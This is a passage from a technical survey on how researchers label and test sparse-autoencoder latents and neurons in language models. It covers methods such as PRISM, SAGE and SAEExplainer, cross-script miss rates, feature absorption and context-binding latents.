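Fuzzing was sensitive even to rewording (0.24–0.27). Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, versus 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing may still be useful for comparing large sets of labels, but a single latent's fuzzing score is weak evidence about that latent.

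These findings support the following protocol:

1. Collect activations from varied text, including long documents, and set some examples aside for scoring.
2. Write one label from the strongest examples and another from examples spread over the whole range.
3. Score both on ten new examples from each tenth of the range and 100 inactive ones, some of which contain the same words in other contexts.
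4. Report the accuracy for each tenth. If it drops for weak activations, state the activation value above which the label applies.
5. Repeat with a fresh sample, and treat the label as uncertain if its score changes a lot.

A label that passes may still fail on text unlike the sample, for example in another language.

### One description or several

No short phrase covers examples about both chemical buffers and *Buffy*. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that, because many neurons are polysemantic, requiring a single description leads to vague generalisations. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) makes the same criticism of labels for SAE latents.

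One solution is to sort the examples into groups before describing them. Kopf and colleagues (2025) do this for neurons and latents in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They rank 512-token excerpts by the feature's average activation and take 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the top 1%. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the excerpts into five groups by repeatedly assigning each one to the group with the nearest average. A language model labels each group from the 20 excerpts with the highest activation. The feature probably has one meaning if the five labels are similar, and is probably polysemantic if they differ.

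Earlier researchers had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a".

To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues generated texts that matched each one and compared the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text. They scored each label by AUC, on which chance is 0.5:

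| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels tends to score higher than a single label because there are more attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The baseline for the 0.85 score is therefore 0.65, and the difference is still large. The average PRISM label was no better than a single label, so a reader shouldn't treat all five as equally reliable.

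The advantage disappeared for SAE latents. Kopf and colleagues take this as further reason to doubt that SAEs make models easier to interpret. But the sampling may be partly responsible. Averaging over 512 tokens favours features that stay active for a whole passage, since a latent that fires strongly on only one word will have a low average. The method also takes all its excerpts from the top 1%, so it separates the meanings of strong activations but misses any that appear only in weak ones.

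PRISM always makes five groups, so it gave nearly the same label several times to one neuron that responded to units of time. For a neuron with eight meanings, some groups would have to combine different meanings. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues) presents a method for image-recognition networks that chooses the number of groups for each neuron automatically. It works on both transformers and convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. The paper uses it to compare polysemanticity across the two designs and at different depths, and to study the separate pathways through which polysemanticity arises.

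Several labels are worth keeping when they predict new examples better than a single label does. But grouping texts by topic can be misleading for a context-binding latent. Its examples might form one group about a casino and another about a hospital, and the two labels would describe the sample correctly but fail on texts about other subjects.

### Testing hypotheses on new text

Grouping only reorganises the examples that researchers already have. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, also create new ones. Their system shows GPT-5 the ten texts that activate a latent most strongly and asks for four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the latent, and the system runs that text through the model to measure the real activation. GPT-5 then chooses one of four responses:

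- accept the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted
- reject it if repeated tests fail
- refine it if the result fits only in part
- keep it but try a different text if the result contradicts it, to find out why (*SAGE* calls this "refute")

The process ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or after a fixed number of rounds. A latent can keep several accepted hypotheses, so the tests determine how many descriptions it gets.

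Failed tests are often the most useful. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their labels, described one latent in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't" and measured no activation. The latent responded only to "can't", so the original label was much too broad. Another latent, in Gemma 2 2B, responded to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. It did not respond to a sentence about a lock on a door.

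Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy measures how often text written from a label activates the latent, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts activations on existing text. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, generative accuracy was 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.67 with SAGE, and predictive accuracy was 0.52 and 0.68. Across the three models, SAGE improved predictive accuracy by 0 to 0.18.

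The evaluation covered only ten latents per layer, so the individual figures are imprecise. Generative accuracy also measures almost exactly what SAGE's procedure selects for, and it does not penalise labels that are too narrow. For the "buff" latent, a label that mentioned only chemical buffers could score perfectly. The smaller gains in predictive accuracy are better evidence that the descriptions improved.

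### Two labels that fitted the examples and failed

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses measured activations to train the model that writes the labels. The researchers add a latent's decoder direction to the model's own activations and first train the model to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia. The model then proposes several labels for each new latent, and another language model writes texts to match each label. A label's score is the latent's strongest activation on any of those texts. Further training makes the model prefer high-scoring labels to plausible ones that score lower. In two of the paper's examples, a sensible label is wrong.

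Neuronpedia labeled a latent in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax, web development and programming instructions. A text written to match that label, about placing a button in a web page, produced an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label was the Dart programming language, its core library and Flutter, a toolkit for building apps in Dart. A text written to match this label produced an activation of 135.54, well above the maximum of 80.59 that Neuronpedia had recorded. The original label was probably true of most of the examples, since Dart code is programming, but it was far too general. Testing the latent on a few snippets in other languages would have shown this.

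GPT-5 labelled a latent in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs", but a sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report produced an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a list of invented titles such as *She Hates Paris* produced an activation of 12.44, above the recorded maximum of 2.97. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label fitted the word, but GPT-5 had wrongly generalised from the examples' grammar instead of the word itself.

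The better labels still need testing. The Dart text mentioned a Flutter file, the core library and several programming terms, so it doesn't show which of them are needed to activate the latent. The text about films doesn't separate the effect of the word "Hates" from that of its setting. It would help to test "She hates Mondays" in ordinary prose and a film title with "Loves" instead of "Hates". Changing one element at a time is the most direct way to find out whether a label should include the context.

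Both new texts also activated the latent far above the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. The "strongest examples" are only the strongest in one collection of text, and that collection may contain no clear case of what the latent detects.

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier layer, its generative accuracy was 58%, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia reached 54–56%, so a stronger language model could achieve most of the improvement without special training. SAEExplainer's labels were also more distinctive, scoring 3.7% on a measure of how often latents with very different directions receive similar labels, compared with 15.9% for the default labels. But because SAEExplainer's training rewards only the strongest activation, it may encourage labels that leave out a latent's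 weaker uses.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to label a latent from its decoder direction, but without measuring activations on new text. The trained model can label latents from SAEs that weren't used in its training, without anyone searching for examples first. With Gemma 3 27B, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of the latents in the main test set at layer 16, and for 27% at layer 53. With Gemma 3 1B, agreement never exceeded 20% on the same kind of test.

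Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with Neuronpedia's labels doesn't show that a description is correct, because those labels are guesses from examples. They filtered out poorly supported labels, but a model trained this way can still learn to reproduce mistakes like the one about verbs. The method also gives each direction the same label regardless of the prompt, so it can't detect content that changes with context. Related methods write a prose description of a whole activation rather than of a single latent.

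### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

All these labels describe what activates a feature, which can be quite different from the feature's effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on text about business competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

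They tested two ways to describe effects. The cheaper one uses the unembedding, a table of weights that the model applies to its final activation to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Applying the same table to a feature's direction d gives

w = U · norm(d)

where U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

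Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested labels against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. For the output test, a language model read three sets of texts, one produced while the researchers amplified the feature and two produced while they amplified other features. It had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating examples passed the output test 49% of the time, and labels based on effects passed 55–57% of the time. Labels based on examples did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71–74% for labels based on effects. Labels based on all the evidence combined usually did best on both tests.

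They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

Some latents have no simple input description. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its input label scored only 0.6 on detection, because the latent is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common.

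A feature's effects on the model's output can also help describe it when there are no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning they had never fired on its texts, and wrote prompts from the tokens that these latents promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only the marker that starts a text and one other token. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to images by giving the model a blank white picture, amplifying one visual feature, and having the model describe the picture.

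### Reading a description from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe latents from the model's weights alone, without any text. They compare each latent with three parts of the model:

- They compare its encoder weights with the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, to find which input tokens tend to activate the latent.
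- They compare its decoder direction with the unembedding to find which output tokens it promotes.
- They compare its decoder direction with the attention weights in the next layer to find whether it changes what a token looks for in earlier text, or how much attention later tokens pay to it.

Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models qualified by the output comparison, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables for input and output, and the two comparisons showed opposite trends across its layers. Latents that matched input tokens were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model, while those that matched output tokens rose from almost none in early layers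 to more than half in the last. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers held when the cutoffs were changed moderately.

Ablation confirmed the predictions. Removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of similar size active at the same place. Removing latents that appeared to direct attention also changed attention far more than removing comparison latents.

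A latent can therefore have a definite role in directing attention without matching any recognisable token. A language model given its activating examples may still name it after a topic the texts happen to share. A name like "attracts attention from later tokens" would be more accurate.

The weights also have limits as evidence. Comparing a latent with the unembedding ignores what later layers do to its signal, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this method weaker in early layers. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, they can show that a latent can affect both attention and output, but not which effect matters in a particular text.

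A large effect does not show that a latent has a meaning, either. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much damage removing them caused. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In many models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation in activations lie along one line. Each SAE can reconstruct that line from a different set of latents whose other components cancel out. Removing one latent stops those components from cancelling, which damages the output. The effect was absent in the two Gemma 2 models, where the line accounts for less of the variation. Before naming a latent for its effects, researchers should check whether its direction lies partly along such a line.

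### When the descriptions disagree

Input and output labels can differ without either being wrong. Each label for the war feature is correct but incomplete, so a good description needs both, such as "active on business competition, promotes words about war". If one label is just more general than the other, the general one is safer for predicting the effects of steering, and the specific one is safer for predicting when the feature will be active.

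Someone who monitors a model for a topic needs an input label with a good detection score, because a false description of when the feature fires causes missed cases and false alarms. Someone who wants to steer the model needs an output label, and should test it at the steering strength they intend to use. Weights are most useful for tracing how one part of a model affects another, and for latents that no available text activates.

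In late layers, a label may predict well when a latent activates and still leave out its main function, since many late latents, at least in Llama, promote particular tokens. He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer's labels, which they had trained on activations alone, in Gemma 2 9B. At 90% of the model's depth, the labels still passed the input test more than 80% of the time, but their output score was the lowest of any layer tested.

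## Testing whether the name holds in new contexts

A label that fits one collection of text can fail on another in two ways. The feature may be active on text that doesn't contain the labelled concept (a false alarm), which lowers precision, the share of the feature's activations where the concept is present. Or the feature may be inactive on text that does contain the concept (a miss), which lowers recall, the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active.

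Suppose a test set contains 100 French passages, and a latent labelled "French text" is active on 80 passages, 76 of them French. Its precision is 76/80, or 95%, and its recall is 76/100, or 76%. Someone who reads only the 80 active passages will think the label is nearly perfect, because they won't see the 24 French passages where the latent was inactive.

### Why ordinary tests overlook misses

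Examples that activate a feature can reveal false alarms but not misses, because a miss is a passage that contains the concept but doesn't activate the feature. Detection scores also use inactive text, but this is usually a random sample, which seldom contains the concept. Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, and the feature is inactive on half of those. About one random passage in 2,000 is then a miss, so a test with 100 inactive passages has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

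To find cases where a latent fails to activate on its concept, researchers need new text that contains the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) produced such text without using labels. For each latent, they showed 15 short texts that activate it to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten more of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

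When a test relies on a label, a failure can come from either the label or the latent. The Dart programming latent that He and colleagues tested, for example, worked, but its original label was wrong. The test by Tian and colleagues uses no label, so a failure points to the latent.

One study tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million entries, measuring each latent's sensitivity, the share of new texts that activated it. Of the 1,347 latents that seemed well understood, scoring at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Human raters, who did not know which texts had failed to activate the latent, judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

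Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These figures are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the examples were cut to ten tokens on either side. In the largest SAE this removed 79% of the latents, including many that depend most on context.

### The same sentences in two alphabets

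The new texts in that test closely resembled the old ones. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels on texts that differed more from those the labels were based on. A label such as "diseases and conditions" mentions no language, so a reader will expect it to hold in any language the model can process. Serbian is well suited to testing this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple program can convert one to the other while keeping the words the same.

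Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and Serbian, and converted the Serbian Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased every sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. Karne then ran Gemma 3 27B on all 3,600 texts and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each.

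Karne first tested whether latents still respond to the same meaning when the language changes. The test measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. Average overlap across layers was 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. At a middle layer, where about 22 latents were active per text, these values would mean about 12 and 5 shared latents. Overlap between paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many latents respond to the same meaning in both languages, so it is reasonable to write labels that don't mention a language.

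Karne then tested individual labels from Neuronpedia. The test used pairs of a latent and a sentence, chosen because the latent was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne kept only latents whose labels described content, not an alphabet or a style of writing. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on every other version of the sentence. The miss rate for a version c is

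miss rate(c) = (pairs in which the latent is inactive on version c) / (all selected pairs)

For example, suppose a latent labelled "diseases" was selected on six sentences and one labelled "ceremony" on four, which makes ten latent-sentence pairs. In Serbian Latin script, each latent is inactive on one sentence, so the miss rate is 20%. In Serbian Cyrillic, the "diseases" latent is inactive on two sentences and the "ceremony" latent on one, so the miss rate is 30%, or 1.5 times as high.

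Karne measured these miss rates at four of the model's 62 layers:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Latents missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text, although the two contain the same words. Labels from a different language model gave almost the same ratios. The gap between languages was wider in the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rates at the deepest layer tested were 54% for Serbian and 6% for English paraphrases.

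The likely cause is how much text of each kind the model saw in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, but Karne did not vary the training data, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

Karne cautions that the differences between languages are upper bounds. Karne selected latents that were active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and the English paraphrase and Russian original only reword those sentences. If an incidental phrase activated a latent on an English sentence, that phrase is more likely to recur in the English paraphrase than in Serbian. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to select latents.

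Recording activity only at the last token may also inflate the rates. A latent that responds to a disease in the middle of a Serbian sentence but is inactive by the end counts as a miss, even though its response may only have been shorter.

Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found a more serious qualification. The label described the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, one latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. Going by the label, the latent arguably should have been inactive in every version, as it was in Cyrillic. The miss rate therefore reflects both latents that respond less to Serbian and labels that leave out part of what the latent responds to.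 An incomplete label can't by itself explain the gap between the scripts, since the label and the words are the same for both.

Some latents generalise widely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes latents, learned only from text, that also respond to images of the same concept. One latent for security vulnerabilities is active both on general discussion of them and on code that contains one. These examples show that a label can hold in very different contexts, but they don't show how often it fails there.

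### Feature absorption

Misses also occur within one language and with very simple concepts. One cause is feature absorption, where a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the SAE training objective can produce it.

The simplest example has two features, "starts with S" and "the word *short*". Their directions, s and t, are perpendicular and have length one. The activation for "short" is s + t, because the word has both features. For simplicity, the activation for any other word that starts with S is just s.

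A person would want latent 1 to stand for s and latent 2 for t. On "short", both latents would be active at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. But the SAE can do better by changing latent 1's encoder weights from s to s − t, and latent 2's decoder direction from t to s + t:

| Word | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | (s − t)·s = 1 | t·s = 0 | s | 1 |
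| "short" | (s − t)·(s + t) = 0 | t·(s + t) = 1 | s + t | 1 |

Both reconstructions are still perfect, and the penalty on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1. If "short" makes up 5% of the data and other S-words 20%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs also require decoder directions to have length one. Latent 2 must then activate at about 1.41, which makes the average penalty 0.27, still below 0.30. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the degree of absorption rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. Training therefore favours absorption whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a general one.

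They confirmed this by training small SAEs on synthetic data. When four features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the table. When the general feature varied in strength, absorption was often partial, and in one case the general latent was active at 0.22 instead of 1. An SAE that limits the number of active latents, instead of penalising their strength, also showed absorption.

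To test real models, Chanin and colleagues used a task with a known answer for every word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the SAE latent closest to it. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. An SAE's sparsity therefore partly determines whether its latents miss words that start with their letter or fire on words that don't.

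One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active. The cosine between its direction and the probe's was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

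To check that the model used this information, the researchers ablated the "short" latent, and the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. When they removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the preference barely changed, which shows that the latent was carrying the first letter for this word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their estimates are conservative because they counted only cases where the main latent was completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominated. They could not measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token, and ablation at the original word no longer changes the answer.

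The name "starts with S" is therefore right for most words but wrong for "short", and the latent's examples don't show the exception. Exceptions depend on which specific latents the dictionary contains, so they needn't follow a rule that a person would guess. The label "the word *short*" is incomplete, because that latent also carries spelling information. Ablating the "starts with S" latent to remove this information would leave it in place for "short". Some newer designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), are meant to learn such hierarchies explicitly.

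Researchers also use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the specific latents disappear and only the general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is the cheaper option. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together, and each adds a distinct part of length α to a shared "fruit" direction. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk and reconstruct the activation perfectly. A single "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

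λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, a latent labelled "fruit" would be active on all the right texts, but no latent would distinguish apples from pears. This loses detail, whereas the "starts with S" latent is inactive on some of the text its label covers.

### Deciding whether the latent or the label is at fault

A researcher who finds a failure needs to know whether to rewrite the label or distrust the latent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for making this decision. The user first compares pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. The tool then shows each remaining latent's examples beside labels from three different language models, and the user judges whether the labels fit. If they don't, the user decides why. Every latent ends up in one of five categories:

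| Category | What the user finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no pattern in common | SAE |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Label |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone | Label |
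| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | None found |

The pairwise comparison can reveal gaps that examining each latent alone would miss. In one pair, the first latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and the second only on "state". Each label was accurate for its own latent's examples. An expert had to read the two sets side by side to see that the "sta" latent left out "state".

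Three experts used the tool on an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours judging 138 to 168 latents or pairs by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of latents fell under the well-explained category, 43–46% under noisy activation, and only 18 to 57 latents under incoherent splitting.

These totals are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful review of 233 latents, using F1 averaged over the five categories. The experts' judgements scored 0.60–0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62, mostly because more of the latents then had a manual judgement.

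The small number of incoherent splits is also only weak evidence that absorption is rare, because the tool by default skips pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity below 0.40. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so the tool would probably have skipped that pair. The tool also relies on existing examples, so it could classify a latent as well explained even if the latent failed on Serbian. One expert asked for a way to enter new text.

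### Two labels that fit the same text

Sometimes a latent or neuron behaves consistently, but two different labels fit everything researchers have tried. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example in which a model translating "doctor" from English into Spanish has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be labelled either "doctor" or "male".

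The choice of label matters because "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from a profession, while "male" would mean that it only expresses a gender the text has already given. More text of the same kind can't settle which label is right, so the most useful test contexts are those where a label and its closest alternative predict different activations, such as sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse.

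Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They argue that a claim about a feature should be falsifiable, reproducible in other kinds of text, and able to predict new behaviour. They think SAEs currently fail the reproducibility requirement and may or may not meet the other two. Their position paper contains no new measurements, but Karne's results support the concern about reproducibility.

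### Giving a label a stated range

A label is more reliable if it includes the contexts in which someone has tested it. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) already record part of this. Beside each description, they store whether the latent is specific to one language and how accurate the description was on real activations. For the latent that is inactive on "short", a fuller entry could look like this:

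| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Words that start with S |
| Location | One SAE with about 16,000 latents, layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B |
| Tested on | Single-token words in first-letter prompts |
| Accuracy | F1 of 0.81 |
| Known exception | Inactive on "short", where another latent carries the first letter |
| Not tested | Words in ordinary prose, other alphabets |

The entry should also give the number of tests, because a few successes are weak evidence. If a latent is active on all of ten new texts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 texts and no misses, the limit is about 3%. Tian and colleagues used ten texts per latent, which is enough to compare thousands of latents but too few to confirm that a particular latent has a low miss rate.

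Researchers can test a label by keeping the meaning fixed and varying the wording, language or alphabet. They should also include very common instances of the concept, since these are likely to have their own latents and so be absorbed. When the latent is inactive, the next step is to check which others are active. If one of them carries the missing direction, the label needs a named exception. Otherwise it needs a narrower range, such as "diseases, in English and Russian".

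A written range will not help every reader. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports an experiment with a different kind of explanation, which lists the inputs that mattered most for one prediction by an AI system. Without help, participants recognised 28.7% of the questions that the explanation could not answer. Stating the explanation's scope raised this by 21 percentage points, to about half, and a conversational assistant that also offered other explanations raised it to 65.7%. Software that relies on labels could therefore check the range itself, for example by warning the user when a monitor built on a "diseases" latent is used on Serbian Cyrillic text.

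## Checking whether the prompt sets the feature's content

A label can pass every test on one document and fail on the next because the document determined what the feature stood for. More examples won't fix such a label, because the feature's content changes with each text. Researchers first need to check whether a feature has fixed content. If it doesn't, they have to look for something else about the feature that stays the same across texts.

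### Latents that follow the current idea

Context-binding latents, which seem to track whichever idea is current, are the best-documented case in SAEs. Sun and colleagues found them among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B. Dense latents often come in pairs whose decoder directions are almost exactly opposite. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. In the middle layers, some pairs stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member often changes when the main topic changes.

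A pair of latents in layer 13 behaves like the layer 12 pair that separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text and healthcare from a press conference in another. In one text, the first layer 13 latent was active on children's mental health and the second on mentions of a podcast. In another, the first was active on promotions at the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's and the second on financial measures.

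Automated interpretation gives misleading results for such latents. Sun and colleagues showed a language model five examples at a time for the "casino" latent. When all five came from one text, the model gave specific labels, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the *Beautiful Creatures* novels, but when they came from different texts, it gave vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

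Some loss of detail is normal, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because five passages from one text share a topic regardless of what the latent responds to. A latent with a known, fixed meaning, such as "French text", would be a useful control. Its labels should mention French in both conditions, even if the labels from a single text also mention that text's subject.

### What steering showed

Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and had it continue the text three times, once without steering and once with steering towards each latent of a pair. To steer, they removed the activation's existing components along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation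 was more like passages on which one latent had been active or passages on which the other had, or answered "unclear".

The main score is the percentage of changed judgements that steering moved in the intended direction. If steering only disturbed the model at random, the score would be about 50%. Sun and colleagues classed a pair as context-binding if its score exceeded 75%, and the layer 13 pair scored 81.5%.

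The judge also compared the continuations with passages from other texts where the same latents had been active. For the eleven best-scoring pairs, it found 2–5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. For the casino pair, the figures were 4% and 71%.

The experiment's design explains part of the gap between these figures, because a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other passages about that casino more than passages about a hospital, however the researchers steer the model. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Adding the same vector moved the model towards different subjects in different texts, so the vector alone can't specify the subject and the rest of the text has to supply it.

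### One hidden meaning or a changing one

Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent has a single abstract meaning that nobody has identified. Suppose the first latent stood for "background facts" and the second for "what someone is doing now". Casino facts and healthcare would then both count as background, while the search for a buyer and the press conference would both count as what someone is doing now. Steering with the first latent would produce casino facts in one text and healthcare in the other, just as it would if the latent were context-binding.

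One test is to write down the proposed meaning and use it to predict which latent of the pair will be active on each passage in texts nobody has examined yet. Accurate predictions would be stronger evidence for a fixed meaning than failures would be against it, because someone might still think of a better description.

An intervention on the earlier text could be more decisive. As the model reads about the casino, researchers could reverse the signal along the pair's line, so that the casino passages carry the buyer passages' usual mark and vice versa, and then steer the continuation as before. Steering towards the first latent should now produce text about the buyer if the line only marks which idea is which, but should still produce background facts if the latent means "background facts". The researchers would also have to check that the model could still answer questions about the passages,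 since the reversal might damage its reading of them. Sun and colleagues left the underlying mechanism to later work.

A polysemantic neuron, unlike a context-binding latent, responds to the same mixture in every text, so a fixed list of labels can describe it. Researchers can tell the two apart by adding texts a few at a time and counting how many distinct labels the unit needs. The count should level off for a polysemantic neuron but keep rising for a context-binding latent. It would also keep rising for a latent with an undiscovered abstract meaning, so counting labels can't settle the question Sun and colleagues left open.

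### Representations built from the prompt

A prompt can also create a new structure. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid, so that a word's neighbours were unrelated to its meaning. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of words generated by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. The prompt never described the grid, so the model could predict the next word only by inferring from the sequence which words followed which.

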